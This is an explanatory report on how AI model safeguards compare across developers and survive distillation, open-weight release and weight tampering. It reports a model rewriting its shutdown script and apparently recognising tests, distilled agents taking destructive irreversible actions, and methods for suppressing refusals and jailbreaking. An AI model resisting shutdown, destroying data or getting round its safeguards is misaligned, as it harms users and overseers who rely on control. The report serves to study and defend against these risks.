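Developers outside the two leading countries also often publish no comparable figures, as with Switzerland's open-weight Apertus models. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the developers checked by hand whether the model would be more useful than a quick web search to someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attack. They also checked versions with the refusals removed. Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested its hacking skill, and the security team judged that none of the findings increased risk. This is a sensible way to test a downloadable model, because it measures how dangerous the model's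 knowledge would be if the refusals failed. But the account is the developers' own, and the tests did not measure how often the model refuses.

Results for South Korean or Indian models are even harder to find. Any statement about "foreign models" in general is therefore based on tests of Chinese models, one French company's models and a few models from other countries.

### Testers' interests and methods

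Nearly everyone who publishes these comparisons has a stake in the outcome. CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to dominate. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Cisco sells protection for AI models, and Chang and colleagues recommend buying it. FAR.AI promotes its own minimum standard for safeguards, including on the leaderboard. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly, and GLM-5.2's lack of refusals supports his position.

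A tester's interests don't make its results false, but findings that go against those interests deserve extra weight. Two Chinese-led efforts, Concordia's monitoring and the Fudan report, put American models at the top. CAISI, a U.S. government body, reported that no public attack could hijack Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A European group ranked Europe's best-known AI company last. These findings make it hard to dismiss either the strength of the leading American companies or the improvement at Z.ai as propaganda.

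Publishing test questions and keeping them private both have drawbacks. CAISI keeps its hacking and biology requests private, so developers can't train their models to refuse those exact questions. But outsiders can't check whether the "sensitive" biology questions were really dangerous, or whether they suited one company's style of refusal better than another's. Emmerson and colleagues publish their code and data, and reword questions to limit the effect of memorisation. The rewording sometimes changed what a question tested. When a person compared a sample of the reworded questions with the originals, 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did.

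Most testers also use AI models to grade the replies, because there are too many for people to read. On the EuroSafeAI index the graders were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, made by the two companies that came first and second. Emmerson and colleagues compared them with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored 0.78 and 0.79 against people, and two people scored 0.82 against each other.

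That is reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't test whether a grader scores its own company's models more leniently. The human check covered only 95 responses, including 15 on weapons of mass destruction, and Claude refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses. Small differences between neighbouring companies on the index could easily be noise. Grading errors are much less likely to explain the 40 points between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Medium 3.5, or the 19 points between Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

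## Whether safeguards pass to a model trained on another's answers

One explanation for weak safeguards in Chinese models is that their developers copied American models by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distill a competitor's model without permission, and over whether the student learns the teacher's skills without learning to refuse what the teacher refuses.

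### Where refusals enter the data and where they drop out

To distill a closed model, called the teacher, a developer sends it a large set of prompts, saves the answers, and throws out the poor ones, such as code that doesn't run. The developer then trains another model, the student, to produce the remaining answers when given the same prompts. Because the developer never has the teacher's weights, the teacher's refusals can pass to the student only through the saved text.

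Suppose a developer sends 100,000 programming tasks to a teacher model that reliably refuses harmful requests. Nearly all the tasks are harmless, but the teacher refuses 20, such as a request for a program that secretly records what someone types. The developer tests every answer automatically and keeps only working code, which removes the 20 refusals because they contain no code. The student model then learns from tens of thousands of helpful answers and no refusals. If the developer had added 3,000 openly harmful requests and kept the refusals, the student would have had 3,000 examples of what to refuse.

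The teacher's service-level filter and account monitoring can't pass to the student. When a filter blocks an answer, the student's developer gets an error message or part of an answer, and probably discards it. A company that relies mainly on filters therefore gives the student few refusals to learn from, however safe the company's own product is.

But the student's developer can also train it to refuse some requests, before or after distillation. A Chinese company that offers the model to the public in China has to do some of this training to meet the national standard. Any further training may also cause the student to stop refusing requests it used to refuse.

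### The allegations

The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February 2026 seem closer to the programming-only example than the mixed one. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools, so the answers may well have included few refusals to discuss weapons.

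Anthropic's statement that such models "lack necessary safeguards" is still an inference, because its post describes the accounts and the prompts but includes no safety test of any model trained on the answers. In the same post, Anthropic also makes the weaker claim that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards.

A developer that trains its model on another model's answers can apparently copy restraint if it wants to. Anthropic says in the post that DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. DeepSeek could have collected Claude's refusals about dangerous microbes in a similar way.

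Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) accuses seven Chinese companies of distilling Claude and says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". It attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, and says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to improve Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Yet two Qwen3.5 models scored higher than Claude 4.5 for resistance to jailbreaks in the *aiXamine* comparison. If Anthropic is right, the scores show that a model distilled from Claude can still have some strong safeguards, but not that these came from Claude, since Alibaba may have trained the refusals separately. Anthropic also accuses Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 had mixed safeguards when CAISI evaluated it.

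By October the claim had become more modest. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that developers have released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". This is easier to defend because it means only that the models' safeguards are too weak for what the models can do, not that they have none.

The September report also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models'. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Customers ask about many subjects, so these exchanges may have contained more refusals than a batch of programming tasks would. Forwarding could also spoil a safety test, since someone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service might have been testing Claude.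 Testers who run the downloaded weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, avoid this problem.

#### The White House memorandum

In a memorandum on April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to PBS (2026). He promised more information sharing between American developers and help in detecting the copying, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). He left penalties for later discussion. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the day before would go further by creating a public list of offenders and authorizing sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

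The memorandum, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, also accuses the distillers of using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. A developer that jailbreaks the teacher and saves its answers may collect examples of the teacher complying with requests it would normally refuse, and a student trained on those examples would learn to comply too. But the jailbreaks that Anthropic describes were mostly meant to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, not instructions for causing harm.

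In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model, to build Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in their September advisory and added that the Chinese government was probably aware of the wider copying. But there is little public evidence for the accusation about Fable. The only distillation case involving Fable in Anthropic's own September report is Z.ai's. The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025.

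#### Replies and criticism

The accused companies have said little in public. CyberScoop could not immediately reach any of the three in February, according to its article *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*. China rejected the July accusation and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers outside the dispute were also sceptical, citing a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

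Critics also point out that the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic loses business if a cheaper model matches Claude, and it used its February post to argue for chip export controls. American developers have themselves been accused of taking other people's work. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, acknowledges that American companies trained their models on text scraped from the internet, often in ways that may have been unlawful. That scraping is a fair reason to object to the word "theft", but it doesn't affect whether distilled models are less safe.

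### Experiments on passing refusals to a student

Researchers have tested this on small open-weight models, most with 2 to 8 billion weights. These are far smaller than Claude or Kimi K3, so the results are only a rough guide to what happened in the disputed cases.

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make three models safer by training them on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. It is the closest match to this question because o1-mini is a closed American model and one of the three, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, is a Chinese open-weight model. All three became easier to jailbreak. Attacks on o1-mini succeeded 3.1% of the time. The rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, while Google's Gemma 2 2B had the largest increase. The rises for Qwen and Llama are small,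 but they are striking because the training was meant to pass on safe behaviour. The researchers used a light form of training that leaves most of the weights unchanged, and fuller training might have worked better.

Other methods do seem able to pass on refusals. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) describes a way to repair a model that has lost its refusals while learning a specialised skill. The student learns from the original, safe version of the model on harmful prompts and from the specialised version on ordinary tasks. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the researchers made a teacher so cautious that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student picked up the teacher's safety without refusing harmless requests.

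A company that copies Claude through fake accounts would struggle to use the first of these methods, which trains the student to match the probability the teacher gives each possible next token. Those probabilities are much more informative than a finished answer, but users of Claude's public service see only the text. The company could still add harmful prompts and train on the written refusals, though the o1-mini experiment suggests this is less dependable.

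Distillation can also weaken some kinds of safe behaviour while strengthening others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary chat models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic text slightly more often (20.3% against 17.7%) and agreed with stereotypes about twice as often (10.5% against 4.9%). But in one privacy test, they leaked personal information much less often (5.1% against 22.4%). A single safety score for a distilled model could hide changes in both directions.

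### Unsafe behaviour that passes through harmless data

A student can also become less safe when its training data contain nothing harmful. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured this with two chat models that already refused harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They found the pattern of internal activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and subtracted it while each teacher ran, which suppressed the teacher's refusals. They then trained fresh copies of the original models on the teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts.

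The table gives the share of 100 harmful prompts that each model answered unsafely.

| Teacher's refusals | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Partly suppressed | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| Almost fully suppressed | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

With the strongest suppression, the Qwen teacher's rate rose by 88 points (from 4% to 92%) and the student's by 54 (from 6% to 60%), so the student picked up 61% of the teacher's increase (54/88). The Llama student picked up 32% (31/96), though the suppression also made about a fifth of its teacher's answers incoherent.

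The row for intact teachers is the most relevant to the dispute over Claude, because Claude's refusals were working when the Chinese companies allegedly copied it. Students trained on an intact teacher's harmless answers mostly kept their refusals, but they had those refusals before the training, so the experiment doesn't show that a model without refusals would acquire any. Teacher and student were also copies of the same model, and earlier research suggests that this hidden kind of transfer may fail between models with different origins, such as Claude and Qwen.

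Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied agents instead of chatbots. They trained a Llama model on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response, which gave it a strong tendency to delete. They had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files, and threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "wipe" or "purge". They trained a second copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

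The researchers gave this student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or take a milder step such as archiving it. Its first action was destructive 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulation where its commands took effect, 33.9% of its attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% for the original.

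Part of the effect came from the shortness of the teacher's plans rather than from deletion. Learning from short plans made students act at once instead of investigating first. To measure this, Dang and colleagues trained another student on plans in the same format from a teacher that preferred reversible actions. That student chose destruction first 6.9% of the time, and 11.2% of its attempts in the simulation ended in destruction, so the format doesn't explain most of the effect. The size of the effect is very uncertain, though, since three training runs of the main experiment gave 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

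Stricter filtering didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another AI model look for any remaining hint of destruction, and it removed only one of 1,200 plans. They suspect that the keyword filter may have passed on the tendency, because it removed the plans for some tasks far more often than for others. A developer could approve every line of training data and still miss a pattern like that, so testing the trained student model is a safer check.

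Transfer was weaker between model families. After training on Llama's answers, Alibaba's Qwen chose a destructive action first 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, and one of the three runs scored below the original. A tendency to delete files is also different from a willingness to help with a weapon. The student models still obeyed nearly all explicit instructions not to destroy anything.

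Caution can pass to a student model too. The student whose teacher preferred reversible actions chose them 82.7% of the time on tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1.0% for the original model. Dang and colleagues had left the cautious actions in the student's training data, so it may simply have imitated them. The simplest way for a developer to pass refusals to a distilled model is likewise to collect examples of them and keep them in the training data.

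### Whether a teacher's filters can limit the student's skills

Kimi K3 attempted hacking tasks without refusing but never completed the most serious kind of exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training on another model's answers, may explain the failure. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so answers collected from Claude would include plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit work. A model trained on them could learn to program well without learning much about hacking. If this is right, Claude's safeguards limited Kimi K3's hacking ability but did not teach it to refuse.

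Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because the filters spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. This suggests that filters can hinder distillation, but that developers can turn to a less protected model with the same skill.

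Other evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic says its research found that distilled models can gain dangerous biology and hacking skills from exchanges that barely mention those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with everything. It published no figures for this. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the White House memorandum's claim that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance" of the originals, citing the hacking skill of Z.ai's earlier GLM 5.1. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, so any gap in Moonshot's training data didn't limit its hacking skill for long.

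Another possible explanation for Kimi K3's results is that it was simply behind American models at hacking, as Chinese models had been since at least early 2025. To separate the two explanations, a tester could check whether Kimi K3 lagged further behind at exploits than at equally difficult programming, and whether models not distilled from Claude showed the same pattern. The hypothesis also assumes that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's answers, which the American government asserts and China denies.

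## What happens to safeguards when weights are published

The comparisons so far mostly covered models as their developers released them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and they can alter the weights to remove its refusals. Meta faces this problem with Llama as much as Alibaba does with Qwen.

### From the developer's service to a private computer

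Suppose a developer offers a model on its own website and also publishes the weights. Someone who asks the model on the website how to make a microbe more contagious faces every safeguard the developer has, and the developer can strengthen those safeguards or take the model off the site at any time.

Other companies can download the weights and sell access to the same model. Any protection beyond the model's own refusals then depends on the host, which can screen requests and ban abusers if it chooses. The developer can't ban the host's customers and generally doesn't know who they are.

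If a company hosting the model bans a user, she can download the weights and run them on a rented server, whose owner probably won't monitor what she does. If the model is small enough, she can run it on her own computer, where no company can see what she does.

| | Developer's service | Another company's service | Private copy | Altered private copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, if the user adds the missing knowledge |
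| Model-level refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak or absent |
| Service-level filter | Developer's | Host's, if any | User's, if any | User's, if any |
| Monitoring and bans | Developer | Host, if it chooses | Nobody | Nobody |
| Fixes after release | Developer installs them | Host decides | User decides | User decides |
| Withdrawal | Developer can withdraw it | Host decides | Impossible | Impossible |

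Developers can't install safety fixes on copies of a model that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and an updated version in August. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the update was much safer. But people who downloaded the April version still have the weaker safeguards unless they replace it, and someone who wants fewer refusals has a good reason to keep the April version.

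### How much protection filters add

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the source of that finding, also compares the August model with and without guardrails, which are protections such as filters added around the model. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that tracks risks across leading developers. The two agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no say over the findings.

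The testers used adaptive jailbreaks, which an attacker keeps adjusting to get past the model's defences. These lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its robustness against attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, so they can't have fully offset the attacks in every subject.

The improvement was largest in biology, where CAISI also found its most consistent gap between American closed models with filters and Chinese open-weight models without them. Concordia tested only one model this way, but its result makes it more likely that missing filters explain much of that gap.

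With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the assessment, which included Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Without them, it broke safety rules much more often. Stan reports that FAR.AI, the California nonprofit, had earlier called the model's built-in safeguards brittle in high-risk areas. Someone who finds V4 Pro cautious on a well-protected service could therefore wrongly expect a downloaded copy to be equally cautious.

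These figures show how much protection filters can add, but DeepSeek's own customers may not get the same protection, because the guardrails may differ from those on its public service. The figures also measure safety rather than skill. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its dangerous skills were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas tested.

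#### The shutdown test

The most striking result concerns loss of control rather than misuse. In tests of whether an AI agent would accept being switched off, V4 Pro rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them, a reduction of about 70%. "Relevant cases" may not mean all runs.

Nobody in such a test is trying to do harm, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model would help a criminal. It matters more to an ordinary business that runs a downloaded model as an agent. If the agent interferes with the controls on the computer it runs on, the business is harmed, and it may not know that the hosted version of the same model has extra protection.

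The percentages are uncertain because Concordia found that the model often identified this kind of test as a test, and it warns readers to interpret the results with care. In a test it has identified, a model might behave better than usual, or it might treat the shutdown script as a puzzle and interfere more than it would in real work. The comparison between 40% and 12% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, if the model identified the test about equally often in both conditions.

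### Removing refusals from the weights

A downloaded model still has its own refusals, but its user can remove them by altering the weights. Refusal training usually changes a model's behaviour without erasing what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research by Jain and colleagues that describes the effect of such further training as a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities. Someone who removes the refusals gets those abilities back without having to teach them again.

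The broadest test of this is *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways and measured how harmful each became. Its main score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether a model complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing the answer is.

For every combination of model and method, the researchers searched automatically for the most damaging settings. They counted a result only if the altered model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, the search could produce models that agreed to everything but were useless. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the general test.

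All 21 models could be altered to score above 0.74 while keeping most of their ability. This is strong evidence that refusals in open-weight models are fragile, but the sample has limited variety because every model belongs to one of three families, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Mistral's models. Some are base versions, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, and five are versions of one Llama model that other researchers had tried to harden against tampering.

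Most of the models were also small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, while the models that worry governments are far larger. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a more limited check on two larger models. The table shows the results for the one method they used on both.

| Model | Developer's base | Harmfulness after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | China | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | China | 0.86 |
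| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | United States | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | United States | 0.93 |

The larger models were no harder to alter, and their scores in the table are somewhat higher. This may be because they write better answers, which count as more harmful once the refusals are gone. With a second method, the larger Qwen model scored 0.88, almost the same as the smaller one's 0.89.

#### Accidental damage

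People can weaken refusals without meaning to. Two of the nine methods in *TamperBench* were ordinary further training on harmless or specialised text, and these also made models more harmful with little loss of ability. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may therefore make it less safe. The company would have to repeat its safety tests after the training to find out, because the developer's published results describe the original model.

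### American weights are no exception

The House Homeland Security Committee warned that anyone could cheaply strip the safeguards from a Z.ai model, but Hossain and colleagues found no sign that American open-weight models resist such changes better. Among unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the highest scores after alteration all fell between 0.86 and 0.90, whether the developer was American, Chinese or French.

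Meta had given the Llama models substantial safety training, while Mistral's 7-billion-weight assistant already scored 0.64 before any alteration, so it had far less refusal behavior to lose. After alteration, however, the two companies' models scored within a few hundredths of each other. Careful refusal training makes a large difference to people who use a model as released, but apparently very little to someone who has altered it.

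*TamperBench* does not cover OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had the strongest safeguards of the open-weight models on the EuroSafeAI index, or the large Z.ai and DeepSeek models at the centre of the political debate. One of these might be harder to alter than the others, but none is likely to be immune to tampering, since even the versions of Llama that researchers had deliberately hardened were not.

Some developers let customers train a closed model further, but only through the developer's own online service. The developer runs the training, so it can inspect the customer's data, add safety examples or test the result before anyone uses it. Hossain and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot impose these defences, because other people alter and redistribute the model without its oversight. The developer therefore has to build any defence into the weights before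 releasing them.

### Ready-made "uncensored" models

People have already published thousands of copies of models altered to remove refusals, so someone who wants one doesn't need to know how to make it. Most counts of these copies rely on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) analysed 8,608 model repositories, or download pages, found by searching for safety-related keywords. It tested 20 representative modified models on unsafe requests, such as those for election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways to evade regulation. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of these requests on average, and the modified models complied substantially more often.

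*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reached a higher number by a different method. It started from 1,218 models already labelled as uncensored, traced how models and training datasets on Hugging Face descend from one another, and used machine learning to predict which other models were uncensored. It identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104. Hugging Face hosts far more models than that, so the two-thirds share doesn't apply to the whole site.

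The number of altered models also seems to be growing quickly. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one technique by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024.

These three numbers measure different things and can't be combined into a trend. A keyword search misses altered models whose names don't contain the keyword, and it may include models with little or no alteration. Several entries may also be copies of the same model in different formats. The counts show how easy such models are to find, but not how many people use them or what for.

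### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. One common approach is to simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that the attacks are less effective. Another, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing on harmful subjects, so that even a compliant answer should be useless.

Developers of these methods have often overestimated them. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier version of *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which observed that developers often claim their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. A step is one small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attacked the same sort of defence, the best withstood only several hundred steps.

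*TamperBench* tests every defence with the same attacks and scoring. The following results cover two defences: CRL, a more recent form of circuit breaking, and TAR, which simulates attacks during training. The testers used versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that the defences' inventors had published, so poor reproduction by the testers can't explain the failures.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score on general test before alteration | Highest harmfulness after alteration |
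|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 45% | 0.88 |
| CRL | 45% | 0.87 |
| TAR | 18% | 0.76 |

CRL left the model's ability intact but made almost no difference to the worst result. TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the general test by more than half, even before any attack. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. Few developers would publish a model that had lost this much ability to gain a little protection.

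Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models. Four left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on the two models where the comparison is clearest. Two others reduced Llama's score on the general test to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing, and the models still gave harmful answers after being altered.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and only a small share of harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama model it reduced harmfulness only to 0.41. None of the tuned defences withstood the full attack. Such training could still be worthwhile if it protects a business that accidentally includes some harmful examples in its data. It is unlikely to stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, because they can keep training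 the model.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training, so that there is less of it to recover. In an August 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues at the nonprofit EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tested whether a model that never learns certain biology is harder to make dangerous.

#### How the experiment worked

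The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models had the same design, but some learned from unfiltered text and others from text without material related to biological threats. Differences between the models therefore come from the filtering and not from different developers' habits.

The researchers filtered the text in up to two stages. They drew up a list of keywords from more than 24,000 documents on potentially dangerous biology and flagged any text containing at least two. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the two-stage version, a small AI model then checked the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones, such as ordinary biology lessons. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

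The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training phase and 9% in a shorter final phase. Using the second stage in the final phase lowered that 9% to about 5%.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second, harder version of the test, the models never saw the options side by side.

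#### What the filtering achieved

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline, including in ordinary school and college biology. As long as nobody altered the models, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on the multiple-choice version.

The difference appeared when the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on biology texts. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Ordinary training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge, so a business could customise a filtered model without accidentally making it more dangerous in this respect.

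Whether 10,000 steps is enough is debatable. The researchers say it isn't very much, because anyone with the skill and equipment for 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Their own attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. They suspect getting good training data would be a bigger obstacle. The set of biology documents and questions they used cost its creators more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, and a government or a well-funded group could probably afford it.

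The researchers also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping this would be harder to undo than ignorance. It gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biology and helped them guess.

#### When the user supplies the missing facts

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models performed well when they had the summary. An agent that can search the web could find such a document by itself.

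How serious this is depends on what the user still needs from the model. If a paper states the answer plainly, a user who has the paper can read it there, so the model adds little. It would add more if it could combine a dozen papers, spot errors in an experiment and explain what to try next. The tests with summaries don't measure these abilities, because each answer was in a single short passage.

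Circuit breaking partly addresses this weakness by making it harder for models to use the attached summaries. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to several other attacks. But when the researchers both trained the models on biology texts and supplied the summaries, none of the defences worked, alone or together.

#### Which dangers filtering can address

Filtering training data seems to work for removing specific knowledge but not a model's willingness to do harm. Other researchers filtered out toxic and generally harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove detailed facts about a virus because only a small share of documents contain them, whereas a model needs no specialised knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. They also suggest that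 a model may need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise what it should avoid.

If they are right, filtering would suit biological and chemical weapons better than hacking. Programmers and security engineers need much of the same knowledge as hackers, so removing it would make a model worse at programming, its most popular use. Filtering would therefore be less useful for the Chinese models that governments now worry about most, since the strongest official findings on Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro concern hacking.

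The experiment also doesn't show how well filtering works for frontier models, which are far larger and reason much better. The 6.9-billion-weight models had no training as chatbots or agents, and they were weaker than other open models of their size. A stronger model might work out some missing facts from the remaining data, much as Anthropic says distilled models gain dangerous skills from exchanges that barely mention those skills. *TamperBench* doesn't answer the question, because Hossain and colleagues tested only defences based on refusal.

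Several leading developers had said by August 2025 that they filtered dangerous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result. A business that downloads a model therefore usually can't tell whether the model has this protection. A developer can find out more directly how much dangerous knowledge is left by testing a copy of the model with its refusals removed, as the Swiss developers of Apertus did.

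### Separate filters that anyone can run

People who run open-weight models can also replace the missing service-level filter. On August 4, 2026, Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model for this purpose (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026). It has 3 billion weights, runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and can check text and images.

An operator writes a rule as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. Shieldstral reads the message and returns the probability that the answer is yes. The operator sets the probability threshold for blocking a message. A lower threshold catches more dangerous messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

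Many earlier filters came with a fixed list of forbidden subjects, which a company could change only by retraining the filter. With Shieldstral, a company that sells tools to security researchers can permit discussion of malware, while a mental-health service can forbid it.

A filter of this size adds about 3% to the computing needed to run a model with 100 billion weights. Mistral reports that Shieldstral matches or beats other open filters up to seven times its size, though these are the company's own tests. The Decoder notes that when Shieldstral has to apply rules unlike those in its training, it trails two filters that reason before answering.

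A hospital or bank that wants to offer its staff a downloaded model can use a filter like this to restore much of what the developer's service would have provided. It could add the filter to a Chinese model as easily as to an American one, so it doesn't have to accept a model's weak safeguards. But it has to know that the filter is missing, write sensible rules and keep them up to date.

Shieldstral, Mistral's content filter, offers no protection against someone who runs a model privately to do harm. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that operators can only run the filter themselves, so Mistral doesn't screen anything for them. An attacker can leave the filter out, or install it with a policy that no content would violate.

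## How downloadable models are used, for harm and for defence

An attacker can strip the refusals from a downloaded model, but this leads to more harm only if the attacker couldn't have done the same damage another way. Marginal risk is the usual term for the harm a model adds to what people can already do with closed models, other open-weight models and ordinary search. A downloadable model that writes convincing phishing emails has little marginal risk, because many other models already write them. One that could guide a beginner through making a microbe more contagious would have a lot, if closed models block such requests and a web search doesn't give a usable answer.

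Each release raises the baseline for judging how much danger the next one adds. Once people can download one capable model, a second with the same skills adds little danger, however weak its safeguards are. A developer can use this argument to defend almost any release, and each developer may be right about its own model while the total danger keeps growing. A government worried about the total danger should probably compare today's models with those available a year or two ago, rather than last month.

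### How widely people use Chinese open-weight models

Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight, according to a report Hall cites from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Mozilla ranked the models by the number of tokens they processed.

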